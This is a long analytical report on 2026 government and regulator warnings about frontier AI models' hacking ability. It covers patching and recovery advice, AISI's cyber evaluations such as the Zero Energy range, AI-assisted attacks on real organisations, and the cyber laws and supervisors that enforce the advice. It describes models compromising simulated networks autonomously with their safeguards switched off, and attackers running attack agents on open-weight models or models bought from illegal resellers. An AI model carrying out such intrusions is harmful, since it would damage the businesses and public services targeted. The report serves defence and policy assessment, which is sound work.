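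A firm can address a flaw within hours by switching off the affected feature or restricting access to it, then test the patch properly before installing it. This makes Haigh's target more realistic, although the firm still needs someone available at weekends.

Some old systems no longer receive patches. In May the NCSC advised owners to bring these systems back into support or replace them, Computer Weekly reported. In December Haigh advised taking them offline if their owners can't scan, patch or monitor them effectively. A factory could follow Haigh's advice by disconnecting an old machine from the network and continuing to use it, but following it would cost more for a company with a 20-year-old booking system.

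#### Detection and recovery

The Five Eyes agencies told leaders to assume that breaches will occur. Organisations therefore need to notice an intruder, stop the attack from spreading and get their systems working again.

To notice an intruder, a company has to keep logs of what happens on its network and have people or software check them for unusual activity. The FBI recommended watching for strange sign-ins, changed passwords and new administrator rights. It also advised companies to preserve their logs, which investigators need to work out what an intruder did.

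An intruder with an administrator's powers may be able to delete any backups connected to the network, so at least one copy should be kept where the intruder can't reach it. The NCSC asks for tested backups because a company that has never tried to restore its data may discover during an attack that some of it is missing, or that restoring it takes three weeks.

Haigh also wanted organisations to practise isolating compromised systems while keeping critical services running. Outside help may be scarce in a crisis because, according to The Legal 500, a wave of attacks can leave specialist firms with more clients than they can handle. A company can reduce this risk by agreeing a contract with a specialist firm beforehand.

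#### Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials is a UK government-backed certification scheme for basic security, launched in 2014. It covers firewalls, secure settings, software updates, user accounts and protection against malicious software. For the basic certificate, an organisation answers a questionnaire and an assessor checks the answers. For the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the organisation's systems.

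Small organisations that get certified can receive free cyber insurance. In November the government announced a £2.4 million fund that gives small and medium-sized firms 75% off a new certificate, according to techUK. Kendall and Jarvis encouraged companies to ask their suppliers to be certified too.

There is some evidence that the scheme works. Horne (2024) cited insurers' research showing that organisations using the scheme's controls were 92% less likely to make a claim on their cyber insurance. That figure probably exaggerates the benefit, because organisations that adopt the controls may already be more careful than others.

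The scheme also allows more time for security updates than the newer advice does. Certified organisations have 14 days to install important updates, which was demanding for many small firms but is far slower than the "hours" Haigh asked for in December. A company could meet every requirement and still be open to attack for two weeks. Horne describes Cyber Essentials as a starting point, according to a comment in Professional Security.

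#### Early Warning

Early Warning is a free NCSC alert service that began in May 2021, according to Slaughter and May's *Free cyber alert service and new guidance launched by NCSC* (2021). An organisation registers its domain names and internet addresses, and the NCSC compares them with information about malicious activity and alerts the organisation if it finds a match. In the year to August 2026, the service notified 8,500 organisations of suspected compromises, according to ITPro.

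The NCSC's Early Warning service costs almost nothing to use, so organisations have little reason not to join. But the NCSC can only pass on signs of trouble visible from outside, and the organisation has to read the alert and respond. If an attack takes less than three hours, the alert could easily arrive too late to prevent it, though it might still limit the damage. Early Warning therefore doesn't replace an organisation's monitoring of its own network.

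### Should businesses use AI to defend themselves?

Official warnings differed, at least at first, on whether to suggest using AI for defence. Kendall and Jarvis did not mention it in April. That month, ASD suggested using AI to find weaknesses and protect systems, and the Dutch agency suggested using it to detect unusual behaviour in networks. NCSC New Zealand proposed that developers use frontier models to check their code before releasing an update, provided they can do so safely.

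By June the cyber security agencies of all five Five Eyes countries had signed a much firmer recommendation. They wrote that adversaries were using AI to move faster and that "Defenders must do the same." But the list of steps Haigh published in December, as reported by Infosecurity Magazine, doesn't include AI.

The NCSC still supports using AI for cyber defence. It worked with AISI on a blog post about using AI to strengthen systems, investigate threats and automate the response to attacks, which AISI introduced in *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*. In July the NCSC proposed a "Cyber Shield", in which some AI agents would look for weaknesses and others would defend against attacks in real time, according to Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*.

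The difference probably comes from the intended readers. A bank with a large security team may gain a lot from an AI system that finds hundreds of flaws, but a small firm that can't fix the flaws it already knows about would just get a longer list. Commenting on Cyber Shield, Kevin Marriott of the training company Immersive asked whether anyone would act on the findings. The NCSC expects well-resourced organisations to benefit most from defensive AI, while those with old technology fall behind and become more attractive targets.

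Automated defence can also do harm. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout supported Cyber Shield but warned that in a hospital or a factory, the wrong defensive action can be as disruptive as an attack. Most firms would therefore be safest starting with AI that finds problems while a person decides what to shut down.

### Who is expected to act?

Kendall and Jarvis addressed UK businesses of every size and in every sector. They said the government was doing its part through AISI, the NCSC and planned legislation, but they asked nothing of the companies that build the models.

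The June statement was mainly for boards and executives. ASD's summary, *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), added financial loss and regulatory penalties as reasons for them to pay attention. The agency heads also called on technology vendors to act, and said that products should be secure by design and by default. Customers who buy such products don't have to find and change dangerous settings.

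Businesses can't repair most of the software they use, so they have to wait for the supplier to patch each flaw. Whitehouse asked suppliers to use techniques that prevent whole groups of programming errors or limit the damage they cause. According to techUK, the NCSC concluded in its November review that finding and manually patching every flaw can't keep pace with discovery by machines. The NCSC's long-term answer is better-built technology, which a small shop owner has almost no power to bring about.

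Horne nevertheless put much of the responsibility on organisations' leaders. He said that if shops ran out of food or the lights went out, leaders might have to explain why they had seen the warning signs and still made the wrong choices. The NCSC also blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed and called for urgent investment. This criticism is fair to a large company that has put off replacing its systems for a decade, but less fair to a charity with one part-time IT worker.

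The FBI's alert was more useful to security staff than to directors, because it named specific services and records to check. It also asked organisations to report suspicious activity to a local FBI office or the Internet Crime Complaint Center. The British and Five Eyes warnings were mostly about preparation.

### What changed between April and December?

The technical advice became stricter, especially on patching and old systems, while the emphasis on basic security stayed the same.

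| Subject | April letter | June statement | December post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | Warns about outdated software; no deadline | Patch faster; no deadline | Address vulnerabilities within hours |
| Old, unsupported systems | No separate advice | Deal with them as "strategic liabilities" | Take them offline if the owner can't scan, patch or monitor them effectively |
| Successful attacks | Not all are preventable, so plan and rehearse | Assume they will happen | Detect them quickly, isolate systems and keep critical services running |
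| Cyber Essentials | Strongly recommended | Not mentioned | Not among the reported steps |
| AI in defence | Not mentioned | Strongly recommended | Not among the reported steps |

Some of these differences arise because the documents were written for different readers. Cyber Essentials is a British scheme, so the Five Eyes agencies had no reason to recommend it, and a technical blog post contains more detail than a letter from ministers. The change in the advice on patching is more significant, because the NCSC asked for faster patching in May without giving the target that Haigh gave in December.

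#### Is the advice just old?

Sam Thornton of the security company Bridewell told ITPro that it was "frustrating" to still be discussing default passwords and exposed systems after more than 20 years in the field.

The officials acknowledge that the advice is old. Kendall and Jarvis wrote that the steps against AI-driven attacks were the same as those against traditional ones, and the Five Eyes agencies described their five actions as "not new". Haigh also acknowledged this in December, but said that "What is new is the urgency". The trade association techUK had taken a similar view in April, writing in *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* that the speed and scale of discovery had changed.

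The NCSC's incident figures support this reply. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began through one of four familiar routes: a public-facing application, a deceptive message, a misused account or a remote-access service. Fixing old weaknesses makes sense if attackers mostly use AI to find them faster.

But urgency doesn't help an organisation that lacks the money or staff to follow the advice. The message was also not new by December, since Horne had called for "10 times urgency" in April.

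AISI's December test also shows why the basics may not be enough, because the models got into a simulated network that already had many of the protections officials recommend. The network had no security team, human or AI, to respond, according to Help Net Security. For organisations that already have the basics, the most important part of Haigh's advice may therefore be to notice an intruder quickly and be able to recover.

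## How good is the evidence behind the warnings?

The officials who wrote these warnings relied on different kinds of evidence. Kendall and Jarvis cited a growth rate that AISI calculated from short hacking exercises, while Haigh cited an attack on a simulated company network. The NCSC's forecasts draw partly on intelligence that outsiders can't see.

### What was doubling every four months?

AISI gives models a set of self-contained exercises in which they have to find a weakness in a computer system and exploit it. The length of an exercise is the time a human expert would need to complete it. AISI then estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

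Length here measures a task's difficulty, not the model's speed. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to solve a reverse-engineering exercise, which involves working out how a program works without its source code. AISI said a human expert could spend about 12 hours on it. An exercise like this counts as 12 hours long, even though the model solved it about 70 times faster.

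In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it put the figure at 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. (These models work through a problem step by step before they answer.)

In their April letter, the ministers gave a figure of four months. AISI had made its February estimate internally and did not explain it publicly until after the letter. The ministers may have rounded 4.7 down, or AISI may have given them a newer figure that took account of Mythos.

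A small difference in the doubling time matters because growth compounds. Something that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year:

| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Growth in a year | A length of 16 minutes would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | AISI, November 2025 | 2.8 times | 45 minutes |
| 4.7 months | AISI, February 2026 | 5.9 times | 1 hour 34 minutes |
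| 4 months | Ministers' letter, April 2026 | 8 times | 2 hours 8 minutes |

AISI also checked whether its February estimate depended on any single model. Leaving out one model at a time gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so even the shortest was slightly longer than the figure in the ministers' letter. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's separate tests of programming ability, which suggests the letter was about right, though it slightly overstated the pace.

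The measure has several weaknesses. AISI has timed human experts on just over a third of the exercises and uses experts' estimates for the rest. Only six exercises take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for those. To keep results comparable over time, AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), which makes the models look weaker than they are.

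Even with that limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest exercises every time. GPT-5.5 always solved five of them, and it solved the sixth too once AISI removed the limit. A test that a model always passes can't show how much better the next model is. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos and GPT-5.5 were the start of a faster trend, and these exercises would be even less useful for measuring the stronger models that followed.

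### Do longer tasks mean more attacks?

An eightfold increase in task length doesn't mean eight times as many successful attacks. If every step of an attack is easy, an older model could already carry it out, so a longer task length adds little. The number of attacks also depends on how many criminals try, how many systems they can reach and how often somebody stops them.

Reliability matters too. If an attack needs ten steps in a row and a model completes each one 80% of the time, the whole attack works only about 11% of the time (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11), assuming the steps are independent and the model gets one try at each. A model can often try again, but in a real network a failed attempt may set off an alarm.

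On the other hand, criminals need far less than 80% reliability. Someone who attacks 1,000 companies and succeeds against 1% of them has broken into ten. For indiscriminate attacks like this, a model could become dangerous long before it scores well on AISI's measure.

AISI acknowledges that its exercises cover only some of the skills a real attack requires and don't show how a model would perform against defended systems, but the ministers' letter left out these limitations.

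### The Last Ones

AISI also tests whether models can carry out a whole attack on a simulated computer network, called a cyber range. The range it used in April, "The Last Ones", represents a small company network with weak defences. The model starts with access to the network, and the whole attack takes 32 steps.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes AISI as saying that two years earlier, the best models "could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks".

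The version of Mythos that AISI tested in April finished its 32-step hack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version finished it in 6 of 10, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With only ten attempts each, chance could easily produce this gap. The later version also finished "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is stronger evidence of improvement.

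AISI pointed out at the time that its ranges, including The Last Ones, had no security staff and no penalty for setting off alerts. The result therefore supports only the claim that a model can sometimes carry out a long attack on an easy target once it is inside. That was still enough to support what Kendall and Jarvis wrote about AI doing work that used to need rare expertise.

### Zero Energy

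AISI then spent five months building a much harder range called "Zero Energy". It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate parts of the network for office work, administration and research. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its design. AISI's earlier ranges had a weak path for the model to find, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says Zero Energy had "no deliberately planted route to compromise".

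The models started with a computer connected to the network but no passwords. They had to gain control of the Windows systems in the research part, and AISI gave them no instructions beyond this goal. Help Net Security reports the results from AISI's technical report, and Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, adds the number of runs:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
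|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An infrastructure problem cut short one other run of GPT-6 Astra, so AISI did not count it.

These results are much more consistent than those from The Last Ones. Twelve successes in twelve runs still leave some uncertainty, but they would have less than a 5% chance of happening if the model's true success rate on this range were below about 78%. The costs cover only the use of the model. A criminal would also have to get a comparable model without its safeguards, which may be the harder part.

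AISI was surprised because, according to Engadget, it had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. AISI also reported that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges.

#### An easier start than AISI intended

AISI made a mistake in setting up the range. A router let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Mathur quotes AISI in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* as comparing this to starting after an intruder has got in.

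Headlines saying that the model "broke into" the network in five hours are a little too strong. The test shows what a model can do once it has a foothold inside a network, but gives much less evidence about whether it could get that foothold. AISI plans to correct the mistake and test both starting positions separately.

#### How realistic was the network?

Apart from the router, several things made Zero Energy easier to attack than a well-run company:

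- Nobody was watching, although the range had automatic protection on its computers.
- AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections, including one for stored passwords, because they didn't work well in the simulation.
- The software lacked any updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The models' safeguards against hacking were off, so a member of the public using the same model would probably meet refusals.

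Other differences made the test harder for the models. There were no employees to trick into giving away a password and none of the forgotten old systems that many companies have, and the models had no internet access. AISI treats the results as a minimum because it thinks a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the model could have improved them.

Most organisations use cloud services to manage accounts and security, but Zero Energy had none. It is hard to say whether this made it easier or harder to attack.

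The most important limitation is probably that the tests had no security team. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run lasted 15 hours, which would give an alert team some time to notice and cut off the intruder.

Haigh took this into account. He was cautious about well-defended organisations, but he also wrote that it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks without help. He inferred this from the test and from the poor security that the NCSC often sees. The inference seems reasonable because, according to Infosecurity Magazine, he thinks Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks, but nobody has published a test of the inference.

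#### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models have reached the company's "Critical" level for cyber capability. OpenAI says a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

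Zero Energy fits the second description fairly well. It says little about the first, because AISI tested the models on one simulated network.

Irregular, the company that ran the test environment in Anthropic's incidents, has evidence closer to the first description. Its FrontierCyber tests use real software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rates were:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
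|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

These figures confirm a large improvement, but GPT-6 Astra still failed most of the medium and hard challenges and all of the elite ones. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so the difficulty labels may be imprecise. Irregular didn't find the perfect result that AISI found on Zero Energy, and a reader who saw only AISI's result might overestimate the model's reliability.

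### Attacks on real organisations

Businesses need evidence of what attackers are doing as well as tests of what models can do. In November the NCSC reported a significant increase in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. Organisations in various sectors had reported attackers using AI agent software designed for authorised security tests. The software automatically looked for weaknesses in internet-connected systems and tried to exploit them. Some attacks disrupted services, and some gave attackers access to systems.

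Attackers could work more quickly and persistently than before, at little cost, though none of the weaknesses was new and the tools were common. They ran the software on cheap open-weight models or bought access to models from illegal resellers.

This evidence adds to the NCSC's annual review, which only covers the period up to August. But most of these attackers were probably not using anything like GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. Their success shows that cheaper models are good enough against poorly maintained systems, but not that anyone has repeated the Zero Energy attack on a real company. Keeping the best models from the public would not have prevented attacks that used open-weight models.

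The size of the increase is also unclear. Folha de Pernambuco gives no figures, and victims can't always tell an AI agent from an ordinary automated program, since both can quickly try thousands of connections. Organisations may also be more likely to suspect AI after a year of warnings. The NCSC may have better evidence, such as software recovered from attackers.

Engadget reported that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, a large public service that pays benefits, had some of its online services down for days after an AI-powered hack.

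#### When will attackers have models like Astra?

Haigh expects open-weight models with comparable hacking ability to appear during 2027. He bases this on AISI's finding that these models lag the frontier by four to six months, Help Net Security reports. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026, so if the lag holds, a similar open-weight model would appear between about March and May 2027.

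The lag between open-weight and frontier models may not hold. AISI measured gaps of six to ten months in 2025, and open-weight models have been catching up since. But AISI has cautioned that the more recent gap doesn't predict whether they will match the jumps that began with Mythos and GPT-5.5. Haigh's forecast of "during 2027" allows for some delay, so it is safer than the lag alone would suggest.

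#### The forecast to 2028

The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* assesses the threat further ahead, up to 2028. The NCSC's analysts combine classified intelligence with information from industry, academic research and public sources. They may know of attacks and plans that no outside researcher could find, but outsiders can't check the classified evidence.

The NCSC considers it highly likely that a ransomware attack using AI-powered malicious software will hit the UK's critical infrastructure by 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. In ransomware attacks, criminals usually lock an organisation's data and demand payment to release it. On the British intelligence scale, "highly likely" means a probability of roughly 80 to 90%.

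This prediction is less dramatic than it sounds, because it could come true without an attack worse than those of recent years. Ransomware is already common, and criminals could use AI for only part of the malicious software.

Horne also said that China is the best placed to use AI against British infrastructure and is highly likely to have the intent to do so. AISI's tests can't help assess that intent, because they measure models, not governments' intentions. China has repeatedly denied similar accusations.

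### Which warnings does the evidence support?

The evidence supports some of the officials' claims much better than others.

| Claim | Main evidence | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities were doubling every four months (Kendall and Jarvis) | AISI's task lengths | Well on the general pace, less well on the exact figure; it says nothing about the number of attacks |
| AI shortens the time from finding a flaw to exploiting it (Five Eyes agencies) | Individual cases such as PHP | Plausible, but AISI's tests don't measure it |
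| A model can take over a hardened network without human help (Haigh) | Zero Energy | Well for a simulated network with nobody responding and a start on the inside |
| The newest models could compromise some UK companies (Haigh) | Zero Energy and the NCSC's experience | A reasonable inference that nobody has tested publicly |
| AI-assisted attacks have increased (NCSC) | Reports from organisations | Fairly well, although the size of the increase is unclear |
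| AI-powered ransomware will hit critical infrastructure by 2028 (NCSC) | Intelligence and expert judgement | Outsiders can't check the secret evidence, but the bar is low |

The claim about exploitation time most needs better evidence, because the advice to patch within hours depends on it. AISI could help by measuring how long a model takes to turn a newly published flaw into a working attack. Its exercises already involve exploiting weaknesses, so it could build on them.

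Horne has said that AI hasn't invented new ways to attack, while AISI describes models devising new techniques, but they are probably talking about different situations. Horne was describing the threat to real organisations, where old weaknesses still work and attackers have little need for new techniques. The models in Zero Energy had to be inventive because AISI had removed the easy routes. If organisations fix their old weaknesses, that kind of inventiveness will matter more.

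### Is the danger exaggerated?

When Anthropic withheld Mythos in April, some people online called it a publicity stunt, according to TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive' for UK cyber security*. They pointed out that OpenAI had also withheld GPT-2, an early language model that turned out to be much less dangerous than the company had feared.

Anthropic had a commercial interest, but its claims were not the only evidence. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said it had found 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox with the help of Mythos. Mozilla had found 22 in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6.

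That comparison isn't a controlled experiment. The two versions of Firefox differed, and a count of flaws doesn't show how serious they were or how much effort Mozilla put into each search. But a twelvefold difference is hard to dismiss as marketing, especially since AISI separately found that Mythos was better at cyberattacks than any other model it had tested.

AISI has no product to sell, but it isn't fully independent of the developers, because it needs their consent to test their models. A report that a model is exceptionally good at hacking may also suit its developer. However, AISI published GPT-5.6 Sol's failure alongside the Astra models' success, and Irregular also found a large gap between the generations. The evidence would be stronger if AISI had tested other companies' models on Zero Energy, which it says it expects to do.

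The case that Anthropic's Mythos was close to the existing trend is stronger than the case that it was a sudden leap. AISI calculated that adding Mythos to METR's programming results shortened the doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4. Another model also soon performed at a similar level. By the end of April, AISI had tested GPT-5.5, which averaged 71.4% on AISI's hardest short exercises, compared with 68.6% for Mythos, according to Digital Today.

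Both models did substantially better on AISI's own cyber exercises than the trend predicted, which is evidence against the sceptics' view. Even if the sceptics are right about the trend, people whose systems are easy to attack should not feel reassured, because a model on a steep trend is just as dangerous as one that arrives unexpectedly. Governments and businesses do, however, have more chance to prepare for a model that follows the trend.

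AISI's failed prediction about Zero Energy is harder to interpret. The models may have improved faster than expected, the router mistake may have made the range easier than AISI thought, or both. But GPT-5.6 Sol presumably benefited from the same mistake and never reached the goal, so the mistake can't explain why the Astra models did so much better.

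## Do the warnings bind businesses or change what they do?

A company that received the open letter from Kendall and Jarvis could ignore it without breaking any law, because official advice creates no legal duties. But legislators had already turned much of the same advice into law for some organisations before Mythos appeared. A power company with careless security may therefore be fined, while a furniture shop usually won't be unless it loses people's personal data.

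UK data protection law applies to nearly every business and requires "appropriate" security for personal data, whatever the organisation's size. In March 2025 the Information Commissioner fined Advanced, a software supplier to the National Health Service, £3.07 million after a ransomware attack. The intruders had used an account without multi-factor authentication, a second check besides the password.

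A warning can also count against a firm after an attack, because the firm can no longer say that it didn't foresee the danger. In 2018 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, fined Tesco Bank £16.4 million over a cyber attack. The FCA stressed that the bank had received a very specific warning and had not dealt with it properly. A letter telling every company in the country to take cyber security seriously would count much less against a firm.

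Directors of listed companies also answer to shareholders. The UK Corporate Governance Code asks boards to declare whether their most important internal controls worked, although a company can depart from the Code if it explains why. The Financial Reporting Council, which publishes the Code, has confirmed that this declaration doesn't require a board to guarantee cyber security, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026).

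### Laws that make the advice binding

The EU's main cyber security law for essential services is the NIS2 Directive of 2022. It covers 18 sectors, including energy, transport, health and water, but leaves out most firms with fewer than 50 employees. Covered organisations must manage their cyber risks, including by keeping backups, dealing with vulnerabilities and checking their suppliers' security. Directors must approve and oversee these measures.

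NIS2 is a directive, so it takes effect through national laws, which member states were supposed to adopt by October 2024. The Dutch law took effect only on 15 August 2026, according to CISO Community's *Cybersecurity Act, Critical Entities Resilience Act formally adopted* (2026). Many Dutch companies therefore received their cyber agency's warning about Mythos four months before they had a legal duty to act on such advice.

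Banks and other financial firms in the EU instead follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied directly in every member state since January 2025. DORA adds detailed rules on testing and on the technology companies that banks depend on.

The UK still relies on regulations from 2018, which a minister told the House of Lords in July were out of date, according to Westminster Brief. The regulations cover energy, health, transport, drinking water, digital infrastructure and some digital services. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add data centres, important suppliers and managed service providers (companies that run other organisations' IT).

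| | NIS2 | DORA | UK bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Mainly medium and large organisations in 18 sectors | Banks, insurers and most other financial firms | Essential services, data centres, managed service providers and critical suppliers |
| First report of a serious incident | Within 24 hours | Within 4 hours of classifying it as major, and 24 hours of noticing it | Within 24 hours |
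| Fuller report | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours of the first | Within 72 hours |
| Who enforces it | National authorities | Financial supervisors, including the European Central Bank | Sector regulators and the Information Commissioner |
| Highest fines | National maximum of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for the most important organisations | Set by each member state | £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, in the bill as introduced |
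| Status in early December 2026 | In force through national laws | In force | Still in Parliament |

These laws require organisations to take measures that suit the risk, but none sets a fixed number of hours for patching. A regulator has to decide which measures are suitable when attackers become faster, and official warnings can influence that decision. An electricity network operator that still took six weeks to patch its internet-facing systems in December 2026 would struggle to defend that as appropriate, although it might have been able to in 2024.

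Canada is also making cyber security programmes mandatory for designated operators. Its Critical Cyber Systems Protection Act became law on 15 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

### How far has the UK bill got?

The government introduced the bill in November 2025, and the House of Commons sent it to the Lords in June 2026, according to MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026). The Lords defeated the government twice in October, once on regular reviews of the law and once on a register of hostile foreign powers. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). In September, the security consultancy NCC Group (2026) expected the bill to become law in early 2027.

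At present, organisations mainly have to report incidents that disrupt a service. The bill would also require them to report significant breaches of their systems that haven't disrupted anything yet, so an intruder found inside a hospital supplier's network could count. The NCSC would receive each report at the same time as the regulator. Data centres, managed service providers and some digital services would also have to notify customers who were probably harmed by an incident.

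#### Who is left out?

On 16 November the Lords' National Resilience Committee called the bill useful but limited in scope (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). The bill does not cover most of the public sector. A senior official in the Government Cyber Unit told the committee that government and the public sector had "extremely low levels of resilience".

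Lord Birt has made a similar complaint about the private sector. He objects that the bill covers only 12 sectors, and he proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience that could recommend adding others, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. The government rejected the idea. In the July debate, it said that it regulates only where it must.

Regulation is a real burden on a business that poses little danger to anyone else, but the government's 12 sectors leave out companies whose failure would hurt many people. Carmakers are left out, for example, even though the 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost the UK economy about £1.9 billion, according to an estimate by the Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent body that rates the severity of cyber events.

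#### The clause on AI incidents

On 12 October the government said it would look at how serious AI incidents and near misses could be reported. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected that this involved no new power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. She also said a reporting duty might fall only on the victims, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*.

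A week later the government tabled an amendment to help it find out how AI cyber incidents happen, with detailed rules and a consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the commentator Smith (2026) argued that the amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. If she is right, the amendment answers one of Polo's objections. How much developers would have to do depends on rules the government hasn't written.

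#### A new duty to report ransomware

On 3 December the government announced a plan that would cover far more businesses than the bill. Medium and large companies in every sector would have to report a ransomware attack within 72 hours of discovering it and tell the authorities if they paid a ransom, according to CNA's *Britain to ban ransom payments, tighten cyberattack reporting rules*. The plan would ban public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms.

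The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* says these measures will go into a separate National Security Bill, so they are not law yet. Organisations that break the ban would face sanctions, including fines, according to Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026).

Some participants in a 2025 workshop at RUSI, a defence think tank, doubted that a ban would reduce attacks much, because most attackers are opportunists and don't choose victims by country. Criminals may also turn to private firms that can still pay. The reporting duty is probably more useful, since it would give the government a better count of attacks. But it would only require companies to report attacks, so a firm that had ignored every recommendation in the April letter could still comply fully.

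### Financial supervisors

Unlike the NCSC, bank supervisors can ask an organisation what it did about a warning, keep asking, and eventually penalise it.

#### The European Central Bank

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises 110 large banks in the euro area (Euronews, 2026). On 7 July 2026, the chair of its supervisory board told the banks' chief executives to assess the new threat without delay and submit an action plan by 31 October (Buch, 2026, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*). Each plan had to set out concrete measures, with resources, responsibilities and deadlines.

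In the short term, Buch wanted banks to patch faster and on a larger scale, improve their monitoring and check that they were managing their suppliers properly. Later measures include replacing old systems and rehearsing for fast attacks on many systems at once. Much of this resembles the advice to other businesses. Buch differs from Kendall and Jarvis mainly in what happens afterwards:

- The team that supervises each bank discusses the plan with the bank and monitors its progress.
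- The ECB compares all the plans and shares its conclusions with the banks.
- Banks must also deal without delay with relevant weaknesses that supervisors had found earlier, for example in inspections or in the cyber stress test of 2024.

Buch also postponed the banks' annual questionnaire on IT risk from September 2026 to February 2027 and offered to consider changes to inspections case by case. This is sensible because the people who fill in such questionnaires are often those who would otherwise be fixing systems.

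The letter refers to DORA but mentions no penalty, and it is not a formal decision. A bank that sent its plan a week late would most likely get a phone call. If the bank refused to act, the ECB could adopt a binding decision and then charge it for each day it failed to comply, or require it to hold more capital. In 2025 the ECB imposed penalty payments of about €190,000, a small sum for a bank, on the Spanish bank ABANCA, which had missed a deadline for assessing its climate risks.

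Other financial bodies backed the ECB. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the whole financial system, published its own warning on the same day. The three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets supported that warning and said they were working with national supervisors to clarify what they expect under existing rules, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, had also increased its attention to cyber security, according to the law firm A&O Shearman.

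#### The Bank of England and the FCA

British authorities had acted earlier but asked for less. On 15 May the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI. They judged that firms should be taking active steps, such as making sure their boards understand the risk, fixing more vulnerabilities more quickly, and considering automated defences. They also told firms to consider whether their insurance was appropriate.

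The statement had no deadline and didn't ask for a plan. In a note at the end, the FCA and the others wrote that it was "not intended to introduce new expectations". The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) nevertheless read it as a clear signal of how the FCA expects firms to interpret existing rules. Both can be right, because UK banks already had a legal duty to keep their important services running through serious disruption, and the statement names frontier AI as something they must now plan for. After a breach, the FCA could ask a bank what it did in May 2026, much as it asked Tesco Bank about the earlier warning.

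#### Rules in the US, Australia and Singapore

Supervisors in these countries also have binding rules to back up any warning they give. US banks must notify their federal regulator within 36 hours of deciding that a serious computer incident has occurred. Australian banks and insurers must tell the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority about a material information security incident within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. The Monetary Authority of Singapore requires notification within one hour of the discovery of a serious incident.

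Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, which is not a financial supervisor, has issued an advisory on the risks of frontier AI. Buch lists it among the guidance for euro-area banks, alongside Australian, British and Canadian publications and the Five Eyes statement. A bank's action plan can therefore include advice from another country's cyber agency, and the bank's supervisor will check on that plan.

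#### Acting without the model

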